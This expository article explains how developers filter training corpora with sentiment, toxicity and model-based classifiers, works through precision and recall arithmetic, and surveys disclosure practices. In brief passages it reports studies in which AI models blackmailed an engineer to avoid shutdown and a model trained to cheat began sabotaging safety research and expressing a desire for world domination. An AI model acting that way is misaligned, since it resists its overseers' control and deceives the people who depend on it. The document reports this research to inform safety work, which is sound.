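# Sentiment Analysis, Classifier Filtering and Synthetic Data for Removing Unwanted Patterns from Training Corpora

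## Training corpora, filters and synthetic data

Developers train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, called the training corpus. The model tends to pick up whatever the corpus contains, so one way to change the model is to change the corpus. Developers run filters, which are programs that score documents and discard those with bad scores, and they add synthetic data, which is text that another model has written or rewritten. Much of this work aims to improve quality, for example by removing spam or adding mathematics, and some aims to keep abusive language, dangerous technical knowledge or bad conduct out of the finished model.

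A language model learns facts and attitudes from the same sentences. To continue an angry forum thread, it has to represent, to some extent, what the poster knows, how they write and what they want. *The persona selection model*, an essay from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that an accurate predictor has to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in text, and that later training mostly takes one such character, the helpful assistant, and refines it. As evidence, the essay cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, and the model also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating, the desire for world domination went away, presumably because cheating on request implies nothing bad about the character who does it. Anthropic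 is confident that the theory captures an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or that it will hold as later training grows longer.

### The stages of training

Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection, is a convenient example because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives sizes for every stage. Reflection lets anyone download its models.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most text. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in general writing. Beam's pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens drawn from 13.7 trillion distinct ones, so the average passage appeared 1.7 times. English web pages and source code each made up about 35% of the mix. Pretraining produces a base model, which will continue any text and has no fixed role.

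Midtraining keeps the same prediction task but uses a narrower range of text. Reflection used another 950 billion tokens, heavy on science and programming, and included some pretraining text so that the model would not lose what it had learned. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks (over 100 million attempts for Beam) and receives rewards for good attempts.

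Most companies rely on post-training to make their models safe. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) collects reasons to doubt that this is enough. Safety training at that stage often affects only the first few tokens of a reply, and further training on harmless material can weaken its effects. Anthropic notes on its Alignment Science Blog that, with existing methods, it can be hard to remove harmful information completely from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. Both problems are reasons to change the corpus before training the model on it.

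### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier is a program that scores how well a text fits a category. Sentiment analysis uses classifiers that sort text by the feeling it expresses, while other classifiers score toxicity, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language. To filter a corpus, a developer sets a threshold and removes the texts that score above it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, used the toxicity classifier Perspective to remove every sentence it rated at least 80% likely to be toxic. A lower threshold would have removed more toxic sentences but also more harmless ones.

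Filters are measured by recall, the share of unwanted documents they catch, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are unwanted. Reflection published both for a filter that looked for faulty transcriptions of scanned documents, in which the transcribing model had got stuck repeating the same words. The filter caught 92.0% of the faulty pages, and 89.5% of the pages it flagged were faulty. It wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages.

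How much that last figure matters depends on how rare the bad pages are. Reflection's rates imply about 5,500 faulty pages in every million. The filter would catch about 5,100 of them and also remove about 600 good pages. If faulty pages were ten times rarer and the filter's error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 510 and still remove about 600 good pages, so precision would fall from 89.5% to about 46%. Any filter for a rare subject in a web-sized corpus has this problem.

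Synthetic data is training text that a model has written or rewritten. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that produced such data for GPT-6 Astra. Reflection used models from other developers to turn research papers into self-contained problems that left out the answer, then checked the results against the published derivations where it could.

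### Manner, knowledge and disposition

The patterns that developers want to remove differ a good deal in how visible they are.

Toxicity lies in a text's wording, and a rater can often recognise it from one sentence, though raters disagree about the threshold for calling a text toxic.

Anthropic has said it worries that information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons could help someone with only a basic technical background build one. A text can present knowledge of weapons-related biology in the polite prose of a journal article, which gives a toxicity classifier nothing to detect. The surrounding sentences may also be ordinary science that a medical researcher needs.

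A disposition, meaning how an AI system tends to act, especially under pressure, is even harder to locate. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes fictional test scenarios in which models from several developers blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such conduct or had failed to suppress conduct that came from the pretrained model. It now thinks the second explanation is largely right. When it ran a scaled-down version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of misconduct dropped only slightly and then levelled off. This result is consistent with the second explanation, but a second pretraining run on a different corpus would test it more directly.

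If the explanation holds, the documents responsible may include fiction about dangerous AIs. Anthropic mentions HAL 9000 and the Terminator as part of the baggage that comes with being an AI. But a novel about a murderous computer is neither abusive nor technically dangerous, so there is no obvious reason to delete it.

### Delete, label, rewrite or outweigh

Deletion is the simplest operation. A developer can remove a whole website, a single document, or only the unwanted part of a document, as Reflection did with sensitive personal information. Deletion also removes anything useful that a model could have learned from the text.

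Alternatives to filtering keep more of the corpus. One of them, labelling, also known as conditional training, leaves the text in place and marks it. Sam and colleagues inserted a special marker into harmful documents, with a 5% chance at each token position, so that their model learned to associate the marker with harmful content. When the model later generates text, a search procedure can drop any continuation after which the marker becomes likely.

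Rewriting replaces the original document with a new version. In the same experiments, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, rephrased harmful passages to keep the factual content and explain why acting on it would be unsafe. A similar process turned the worst passages into short dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a refusal with reasons.

Outweighing leaves the unwanted document alone and adds enough text of another kind to change the balance. Developers can repeat existing text, which is called upsampling. Reflection used upsampling to favor high-quality text. It sorted English web text into twenty tiers, kept the best nine, and repeated the top material up to about twice. Developers can also add new text, as Anthropic did when it trained models on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories in which AIs behave admirably. Rewriting and new text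 both raise the share of model-written material in a corpus, which risks model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy that can follow when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier ones.

### From word lists to model raters

The earliest of these models needed little filtering because their developers chose sources by reputation. Google trained its 2018 model BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models and their datasets, found no quality checks or filters for BERT.

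Developers who trained models on the open web had to choose which pages to include. The OpenWebText corpus included only pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise text resembling Wikipedia, books and OpenWebText, and removed pages that were too dissimilar. Other developers targeted harmful content directly with blocklists, which flag a document if it contains a listed word or comes from a listed site. Google's C4 corpus, for example, was filtered using a list of sexual terms.

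Trained toxicity classifiers assess a whole passage, so they can in principle distinguish a slur from a discussion of one. The developers of the Pile, Gopher and Dolma all used such classifiers, though not the same one. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* mentions another, HateBERT, a version of BERT retrained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse. For GPT-4, OpenAI used both its own classifiers and a word list to find and remove inappropriate erotic text.

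Toxicity classifiers can have rather different definitions of "toxic", so a developer who chooses a classifier also chooses a definition. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, looking only at text that named a person. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged, profanity-check also flagged only 35.8%.

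Quality filters cannot replace filters for harmful content, because abusive text can be well written and most badly written text is harmless. In the same test, a classifier that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of the sentences but kept more than 90% of those that the other tools had flagged as harmful.

The newest raters are large language models. A developer writes instructions describing what to look for, and the model judges each document. Running a large model over a whole web crawl would be very expensive, so Reflection used one to label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a small classifier to imitate the labels. Given one document the large model would keep and one it would reject, the small classifier ranked the first higher about 95% of the time. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used open classifier, did so 66% of the time, where guessing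 would give 50%. The comparison favors Reflection's classifier because the same large model produced both its training labels and the test labels. Training runs gave stronger evidence. When the new classifier was used to choose which English web text to repeat, models needed about a quarter less computation to reach the same accuracy on general web text than with DCLM, another open classifier.

Safety raters work in a similar way. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) includes MD-Judge, a language model fine-tuned to recognise 66 categories of harm. The older lists are still in use, however. Reflection recorded roughly forty measurements for each web page, including a count of blocked words and a check of the address against a blocklist.

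### What developers disclose

Reflection describes its quality filtering in unusual detail. Its English web text started at 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates left 52.7 trillion, simple rules on features such as length and repetition reduced that to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers reduced it to 9.7 trillion. Reflection wrote its own rules because a common older set would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in its selected web pages on mathematics, science and programming.

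Reflection removed duplicates, filtered out sexually explicit and similar content, and scrubbed sensitive personal information. It describes this safety filtering in a single paragraph, without thresholds, error rates or volumes, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future models. Its long discussion of safety training is almost entirely about post-training.

Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey suggests that this imbalance is typical. They sorted filtering approaches into eight types, ranging from trusted sources and blocklists to human review and bare statements that a company had applied its safety policy. The first wave of developers ignored the problem, while the second published its filters, and sometimes the unfiltered data too, so that others could check the results. More recent reports tend to give generic descriptions, and those for DeepSeek-V3 and Mixtral mention no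 filter for harmful content at all. The survey covers models only up to 2024, but company statements from 2026 are much the same. Anthropic (2026) mentions only "deduplication and classification" when describing the data for Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 refers to safety classifiers that help reduce harmful or sensitive content, including sexual content involving minors, but does not say how much they remove.

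Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* puts this requirement into practice. The template covers how the provider removes illegal content, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The EU's AI Office has had the power to check compliance since August 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI states that its measures "may include" keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Readers cannot tell from this wording which of these OpenAI used, or estimate the precision or recall of any of them.

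*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models and found that training data was among the least transparent subjects. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New questions and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but companies included in both years also scored lower, Meta by 29 points and Mistral by 37. IBM scored 95, so a company can evidently disclose nearly all of this information and still sell models.

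## What sentiment classifiers measure and what they miss

A sentiment classifier estimates polarity, meaning how positive or negative a text sounds. Companies mostly use such classifiers to sort product reviews and customer complaints. A developer using one to clean a training corpus needs to know how often the score is wrong and whether negative text is the text to remove.

### From word lists to prompts

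The simplest method adds up the values of individual words. VADER, a free scoring tool first described in 2014, uses a lexicon of about 7,500 words, emoticons and slang terms. According to VADER's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*, ten people rated each candidate term from −4 to +4, and the developers kept the terms whose ratings were roughly consistent and had a non-zero average. "Good" has a value of 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. To score a sentence, VADER adds up the values and, according to its *About the Scoring*, scales the total to between −1 and +1. For a total of s, the formula is s / √(s² + 15). In "The book was good", only "good" is in the lexicon, so s is 1.9 and the score is 0.44.

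In "At least it isn't a horrible book," the writer is defending the book, but simple addition gives −2.5, and so a score of −0.54. VADER therefore has a rule for negation, which multiplies the negated word's value by −0.74. This makes s equal to 1.85 and the score 0.43, the figure in VADER's *Python Code Example*. The sign is now right, but "not horrible" scores almost the same as "good", which few readers would agree with.

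A negation rule must also define which words the negation covers. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2019), in *Subversive Toxicity Detection using Sentiment Information*, contrast a film that is "not good or interesting", where both adjectives are negated, with one that is "not good but interesting", where only the first is. A rule that negated the next five words identified exactly the right words in only 9% of their test sentences. Analysing the grammar raised this to 43% but took almost thirty times as long, so they used the five-word rule. Only 394 words appeared in all six of the lexicons they compared, and "joke" was positive in some lexicons and negative in others.

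Irony is harder still, because there may be no word like "not" to look for. VADER's formula gives "Great, another Monday" a score of 0.62 because of the word "great". *Using Sentiment Information for Preemptive Detection of Toxic Comments in Online Conversations* (2020) found that strongly positive words were a poor sign that a conversation would stay friendly. Two likely reasons were sarcasm and phrases like "pretty useless", in which "pretty" counts as praise.

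A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead of a fixed list. Early classifiers treated a document as an unordered bag of words. *Language-Independent Sentiment Analysis Using Subjectivity and Positional Information* (2019) reports that they struggled with film reviews, partly because much of a review just retells the plot. Newer classifiers take word order into account, which helps with sentences like one in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026). The reviewer credits a film with good ideas and decent performances, then adds "but the result is disappointing". The verdict is negative even though the sentence contains more praise than criticism. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested word counting and a classifier based on BERT on the same film-review sentences. Counting positive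 and negative words was correct 69.6% of the time, compared with 92.7% for the classifier.

The newest method is to ask a general-purpose language model for the label without training it for the task. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research from 2024 in which GPT-4 matched or beat specialised sentiment classifiers. It also cites a test in which eleven language models were worse at detecting sarcasm than smaller models trained for the task. Language models have since become better at identifying the target of a criticism. *Elite Polarization in European Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) gives the example "the ruling party suffocates the opposition-governed cities", which weaker models misread as criticism of the opposition. By 2026 the leading open-weight models had largely stopped making this mistake.

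### Polarity errors in language models

Much of the text in a training corpus is neither positive nor negative, and language models seem to classify this text less well. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi et al., 2025) tested five models on about 20,000 short social media posts that human annotators had labelled neutral. The models labelled between 62.5% and 91.3% of the posts positive or negative, depending on the model and dataset. Smaller classifiers trained on each dataset made this mistake 27.3% and 21.0% of the time. GPT-3.5, for example, rated "I'm surprised that it will be Monday tomorrow" as negative, on the grounds that the writer was not looking forward to the working week. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

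The direction of the error matters for filtering, because a filter that deletes whatever a model labels negative also deletes the neutral text the model mislabels as negative. In GoEmotions, one of the two datasets, the five models labelled between 43% and 81% of the neutral comments negative.

Some of this is probably disagreement about what "neutral" means. The annotators gave that label to a headline about "courageous Americans" resisting media pressure to be thin, and GPT-3.5 called it positive, which does not seem unreasonable. Chen and colleagues also tested the classifier trained on the other dataset, a collection of tweets, on GoEmotions. Its error rate on neutral text rose from 27.3% to 57.2%, so part of its advantage came from learning one group of annotators' conventions. The language models were also fairly old, and the strongest was GPT-4 Turbo.

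*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 500 French and 500 Japanese product reviews, half of them positive. All three were right 95–97% of the time. In French, though, they recognised 99.2% of the negative reviews but only 91.6–94.4% of the positive ones. Most of the misclassified positive reviews came from satisfied customers who mentioned a drawback, using words such as "mais" (but) or "problème".

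A smaller classifier, mDeBERTa, had the opposite problem in Japanese. It missed 39 of the 250 negative reviews, nearly all of which expressed the complaint indirectly or surrounded it with praise. The large models classified more than four-fifths of those 39 correctly. Rajiv and colleagues left out three-star reviews and allowed only the labels "positive" and "negative", so their results cannot show whether newer models still detect sentiment in neutral text.

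### Negative, toxic and harmful text

Even a perfect polarity score would be a poor guide to what should be deleted. Four invented examples show why.

| Text | Polarity | Toxic wording | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obituary by a grieving daughter | Negative | No | No |
| A warm, courteous appeal to drive a minority out of town | Positive | No | Yes |
| A history book that quotes a slur from an old poster | Neutral | Only in the quotation | No |
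| Instructions for making a nerve agent, in the style of a laboratory manual | Neutral | No | Yes |

A filter for negative polarity would delete the obituary and a blocklist of slurs would delete the history book, but both filters would keep the two harmful texts. Toxicity filters can also delete ordinary writing by some social groups.

Researchers who label text treat sentiment, toxicity and hate speech as separate properties. *Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) describes Icelandic blog comments labelled for 25 properties. Negative sentiment meant dissatisfaction, criticism, anger or disappointment. Toxicity meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable behaviour that might make others feel unwelcome. Hate speech meant threats, defamation or denigration based on characteristics such as religion or nationality, in line with Icelandic criminal law. Before any human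 labelling, GPT-4o mini rated about 800,000 comments. It rated more than 180,000 as negative but gave only 6,672 the highest rating for hate speech. Even if all 6,672 were negative, deleting negative comments to remove hate speech would also remove at least 25 other comments for each hateful one.

Promoting something dangerous is also different from discussing it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) estimated that 2.1–4.1% of the pages in large web corpora promote harm, such as racial hatred, fraud or self-harm, and that another 3.4–10.6% discuss the same subjects without promoting them. The second group includes news reports of violence, studies of conspiracy theories and medical advice on eating disorders. These pages can be grim to read, but a model probably needs them to answer questions on such subjects sensibly.

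### Sentiment as a clue to disguised abuse

Polarity may still help as one signal among several. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury reasoned that users trying to evade a moderation filter would find it harder to hide a hostile tone than to disguise an abusive word. They first measured the correlation between sentiment and toxicity in comments from Reddit and two datasets of Wikipedia discussions. The correlations ranged from about −0.20 to −0.40, so more negative comments tended to be more toxic, but even a correlation of −0.40 means that sentiment accounts for only 16% of the variation in toxicity.

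They then trained a neural network to recognise toxic comments, with and without sentiment scores for the individual words. To imitate evasive users, they replaced common abusive words in the test comments with harmless ones. On one of the Wikipedia datasets, released for a Kaggle competition, this cut the accuracy of the network without sentiment scores from 93.2% to 77.2%. Adding the scores raised accuracy to 80.1% and the share of toxic comments caught from 58.8% to 65.6%. In one case, the scores enabled the network to catch a comment it had missed once the insult was disguised, because the rest of the comment was plainly negative.

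Sentiment recovered about 3 of the 16 points lost to the disguise. On the other two datasets it recovered less than one point, and on undisguised comments it never added more than half a point. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury acknowledge that fraud and sexual grooming tend to use positive language, so sentiment would be misleading in those cases.

Developers can now use a language model to classify harm directly. Mendu and colleagues wrote a long prompt that defines five kinds of harm and tells the model to decide whether a page promotes them or only discusses them. They tested it with GPT-4o on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. It identified 79% of the pages that promoted harm, and 87% of the pages it flagged did promote harm. The toxicity classifier Perspective had similar precision, 80%, but identified only 51% of the harmful pages. The comparison is a little unfair because Perspective's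 developers built it mainly to detect hateful and sexual language, not fraud or false medical claims.

The method still depends heavily on the model. Mendu and colleagues tuned the prompt for GPT-4o, and recall dropped to 3% when they used it with a smaller open model. As Reflection did for quality, they trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate the large model's labels, using about 253,000 pages from three web corpora. HarmFormer reproduced the labels well overall, with 88% precision and 81% recall, but for hate and violence it caught only 44% of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled as promoting harm. News reports were a major source of error for both the prompt and HarmFormer, because neither could reliably distinguish a reporter's purpose from that of the hateful speaker being quoted.

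### A blocklist that uses negative words

No published account describes filtering a large training corpus on polarity alone. None of the eight types of harm filter in Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey removes text simply for being negative. Many developers disclose too little to rule out such filtering, but it would be an odd choice given the errors described above.

The closest documented case combines negative words with a particular subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training text contains so many stories and warnings about badly behaved AI. They needed a corpus with almost none of that material, so they wrote a blocklist with two rules.

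One rule flags a document that contains both a term for an intelligent entity and a negative term. It uses 128 entity terms, such as "AI", "robot" and "autonomous system", and 336 negative terms: 172 verbs ("kills", "deceives"), 112 adjectives ("dangerous", "evil"), 19 nouns and 33 terms about extinction and similar risks. That makes about 43,000 possible pairs. The two terms can be anywhere in the document, and the rule doesn't check whether one describes the other. An article that mentions a robot vacuum cleaner at the start and a dangerous road at the end would match.

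The other rule flags any document that contains even one of 221 terms. These include fictional villains such as HAL 9000 and Skynet, but also the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical vocabulary such as "LLM" and "transformer". The rule would presumably also remove an engineer's guide to electrical substations, because it would mention electrical transformers.

Tice and colleagues tuned the list on 529 documents they had labelled by hand. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AI systems or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people, while removing less than 10% of the training data. It met both targets, flagging 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The perfect recall is weak evidence of how well the list works on other documents, since they adjusted it until it caught those same 230. They replaced the removed documents with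 repeats of ones that had passed the filter, so the corpus stayed the same size.

Most of the flagged documents matched an entity term and a negative term. One was a news report about a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University, where a US Defense Department advisory board heard opinions on the ethical use of military AI. The report mentions a robot that searches for land mines, and no AI system in it does anything wrong. Another was a podcast transcript, most of it an advertisement for a free networking course. At the end, a guest remarks that humans would always be at war with an equally intelligent species. A third was an article that praises AI for helping to diagnose cancer, then lists six kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid.

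The negative nouns include "goals" and "consciousness", neither of which is unpleasant. They are on the list because they often occur in writing about dangerous AI, so the rule has little to do with sentiment in the usual sense. "Goals" also occurs in writing about football, and "consciousness" in writing about philosophy.

Tice and colleagues knowingly accepted these mistakes because an experiment on the effect of AI stories fails if many of the stories stay in, whereas losing some harmless articles matters less. In their tests, the model trained on filtered data chose harmful actions less often, although adding stories about well-behaved AI worked much better. They consider the blocklist unsuitable for training a commercial model and suggest that trained language models could filter more precisely.

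### Training for equal sentiment

A sentiment classifier can also change a model without removing any text. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-2 to continue sentences such as "My friend is a baker, and we". They generated 1,000 continuations for "baker" and 1,000 for "accountant", and a sentiment classifier rated the ones about bakers more positive. The model had presumably learned this difference from its training text.

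To measure the gap, suppose S is the sentiment score of a continuation about a baker, S′ the score of one about an accountant, and both lie between 0 and 1. Pick a threshold t and compare the shares of continuations that score above it. The gap is the average difference over all thresholds:

W = average over t of |P(S > t) − P(S′ > t)|

It is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they are as far apart as possible. For bakers and accountants it was 0.13.

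Huang and colleagues then trained two models, one on news articles and one on Wikipedia. They trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from each model's internal state, and continued training the models on passages that mentioned the occupations, countries or personal names under study. During this stage they swapped one occupation for another and added λ times the resulting change in the classifier's output to the ordinary prediction error. A larger λ puts more weight on equal treatment.

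When human raters judged the sentiment, the gap between "designer" and "accountant" fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and the gap between sentences beginning "Libya is" and "Iceland is" fell from 0.291 to 0.155. These figures rest on only 50 continuations for each opening, but automatic scoring of much larger samples also showed a reduction. Huang and colleagues used three sentiment scorers for that, one of which simply counted opinion words, because trained classifiers can themselves be biased about social groups.

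With the penalty at its highest λ, the share of the news model's continuations that were clearly relevant to the opening fell from 17.9% to 8.4%, and the share that repeated the occupation fell from 9.9% to 2.4%. Some of the added fairness therefore came from text that had less to do with the person's job.

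## How a filter is built and run over a corpus

A developer building a filter first has to write down what it should remove. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous technical knowledge. Their definition includes symptoms, treatments, drug research and human anatomy. It excludes veterinary medicine, psychiatry, epidemiology and pregnancy, though many doctors would call some of these medical. They also told the rater to judge a document by its subject rather than its vocabulary, so an article on hospital budgets should stay in the corpus even if it contains many medical words.

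The next step is to label examples. Glarou and Jaggi had Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, sort 50,000 randomly chosen web documents into five classes, one of them medical. The model judged each document five times, and they kept the majority answer. They then labelled 300 documents by hand to see how often the model was right. The usual measure for such a comparison is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

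F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A filter with 90% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average of the two is 0.50. Qwen3-30B had an F1 of 0.89 against the hand labels.

Glarou and Jaggi then trained a much smaller classifier to imitate the large model's labels, as Reflection did. An existing text encoder turns each stretch of a document into a list of numbers. The classifier averages these lists and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. Its F1 was 0.78 on documents it had not seen in training. That figure measures agreement with Qwen3-30B, so it doesn't count mistakes that the two models share.

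The same classifier can make a cautious filter or an aggressive one, depending on the threshold.

| Threshold | Medical documents caught (recall) | Flagged documents that are medical (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| High, flagging 5% of the text | 51% | 94% |
| Chosen for the best F1 | 85% | about 72% |
| Low, flagging 20% of the text | 99% | 45% |

Glarou and Jaggi filtered with the low threshold, so more than half of the documents they removed were not medical. They accepted this because a model can learn a lot about a subject from the few documents a filter misses. They used the high threshold to pick documents that they would train the model to predict badly, because a non-medical document in that set would have damaged knowledge they wanted to keep.

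### When the unwanted text is rare

Medical text is an easy target in that it is relatively common. Glarou and Jaggi's figures imply that it makes up about 9% of their corpus, and many harmful subjects are much rarer.

Suppose 10,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000, or 1%, are unwanted. A classifier with 95% recall catches 9,500 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the 990,000 good documents, or 49,500, then only 16% of the 59,000 documents it flags are unwanted.

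Real classifiers can do worse than this. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports an audit of 975 web documents that a safety classifier had placed in its most severe category. A second rating confirmed only 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% to be benign. Typical false alarms were website registration records, safety data sheets, source code and spam.

Developers can improve precision by running two filters in sequence. A fast filter processes every document and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one, and the pipeline removes only the documents that both flag. Suppose the fast filter has 98% recall and wrongly flags 8% of good documents. It passes on 9,800 unwanted documents and 79,200 good ones, so the slower filter processes 89,000 documents instead of a million. If the slower filter performs as before, it flags 95% of those unwanted documents (9,310) and 5%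 of the good ones (3,960). Precision rises to 70%, but recall falls to 93% because either filter can miss an unwanted document.

This calculation assumes that the costly classifier keeps its error rates on the escalated documents, which are the ones it is most likely to misclassify. If the same words cause false positives in both filters, all 49,500 of the good documents that the costly classifier wrongly flags could be among the 79,200 that reach it. Precision would then be back at 16%, and the cheap filter would have saved money without making the result more accurate. Recall depends much less on the assumption, and with these figures it has to be between 93% and 95%.

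The saving in compute can be large. In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the Russian search company Yandex wanted to find factual web pages worth training a model on. Running its 8-billion-parameter classifier over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 hours on a single AI chip. Yandex ran filters that need less compute first, so the classifier had to process only about 5% of the corpus. The pipeline kept around 95% of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the compute.

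Yandex also trained a classifier one-sixteenth the size on the same labels. The two had similar accuracy scores, but the small one rejected many documents that the large one ranked highly. Adding those documents to the training corpus produced the most consistent gains on Yandex's tests. The small classifier was therefore rejecting some of the best material, which the accuracy scores did not show.

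The low-compute stage can use a word list or simple rules instead of a model. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a word list that passes about 90% of documents without further checks, and *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a pipeline that begins with simple rules about a page's form. A model then scores the remaining pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and the pipeline drops any page that falls short on even one of the four. This step cut 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. Requiring a page to pass every test increases the share of good pages wrongly rejected. If each of four tests wrongly rejected 5% of good pages, and their errors were independent, together they would reject about 19%.

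### Replacing and auditing

Most pipelines delete flagged documents whole, though *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens. Both shrink the corpus. A model trained on less text may do worse for that reason alone, so a researcher comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one has to replace the removed text. Tice and colleagues did this by repeating documents that had passed their blocklist. The other option is to start with a larger pool, so that enough text remains after filtering. This avoids extra repetition, but the developer needs spare text and has to filter that too.

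The last step is to check a sample of both the flagged and the kept documents by hand. The flagged documents give an estimate of precision, but estimating recall also requires the kept documents, because they include every document the filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that no amount of labelling among the flagged documents can put a useful limit on what the filter missed.

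Checking a filter's recall can require reading many documents. The two-stage filter in the example leaves 690 unwanted documents among the 986,730 it keeps, or about 7 in every 10,000. To show that its recall is at least 90%, an auditor must show that at most 1,000 remain. Finding none in a random sample of 3,000 would show this with 95% confidence. But a sample of that size would contain two on average, so the audit would probably fail even though the filter meets the target. With a sample of about 30,000, the audit would have roughly an even chance of success.

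A small number of misses can also make a filter look better than it is. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give the example of an audit showing that missed documents make up at most 0.5% of a corpus. If only 1% of the corpus was unwanted before filtering, the filter may have missed half of the unwanted documents. They add that the developer must settle on the filter before looking at the audit labels. Anyone who adjusts the filter in response to an audit needs a new sample for the next audit.

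### Anthropic's 2025 experiment

Anthropic has published an experiment that includes most of these steps. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what was left. They compared five kinds of scorer:

- **Prompted classifier:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, judges each document against written rules about harmful content.
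- **Fine-tuned classifier:** a much smaller language model learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- **Holdout loss:** two models try to predict the document, and only one of them has seen harmful text, either in training or in its prompt. If that model predicts the document much better, the document is probably harmful.
- **FastText:** a very cheap classifier looks only at which words and pairs of words appear.
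- **Name matching:** a program measures how densely a document mentions the items on a list of sensitive names.

The prompted classifier had the highest F1, 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Chen and colleagues did not calculate an F1 for name matching, which they designed to catch only some of the harmful text.

They had no labelled documents to test the scorers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A version of the same model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction.

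A classifier with a high F1 on a test set like this can still have low precision on a real corpus. Suppose half of the test documents were harmful and the fine-tuned classifier had 94% precision and 94% recall. It would then have flagged 6% of the harmless documents. At the same error rates, its precision would be about 14% on a corpus where 1% of the documents are harmful.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried combining that classifier with other scorers. Adding name matching did not consistently improve the filter. Adding the prompted classifier as a second step made the filter worse, although by the arithmetic above it should have helped, since it had ranked first. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly better on the weapons test than a model trained on unfiltered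 text.

Chen and colleagues think the likely reason is that real documents differ from the synthetic ones they used to rank the scorers. That seems plausible, because an answer to an exam question stays on its subject, whereas a web page may mention something dangerous in passing. They also suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, so a classifier does better by learning from examples. They report no experiment that would distinguish between the two explanations.

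Testing on real documents would at least remove the mismatch. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the developers of Apertus, a Swiss open model, did this for their post-training data. Volunteers labelled a representative sample, and the developers compared several classifiers on it before choosing one to label the rest.

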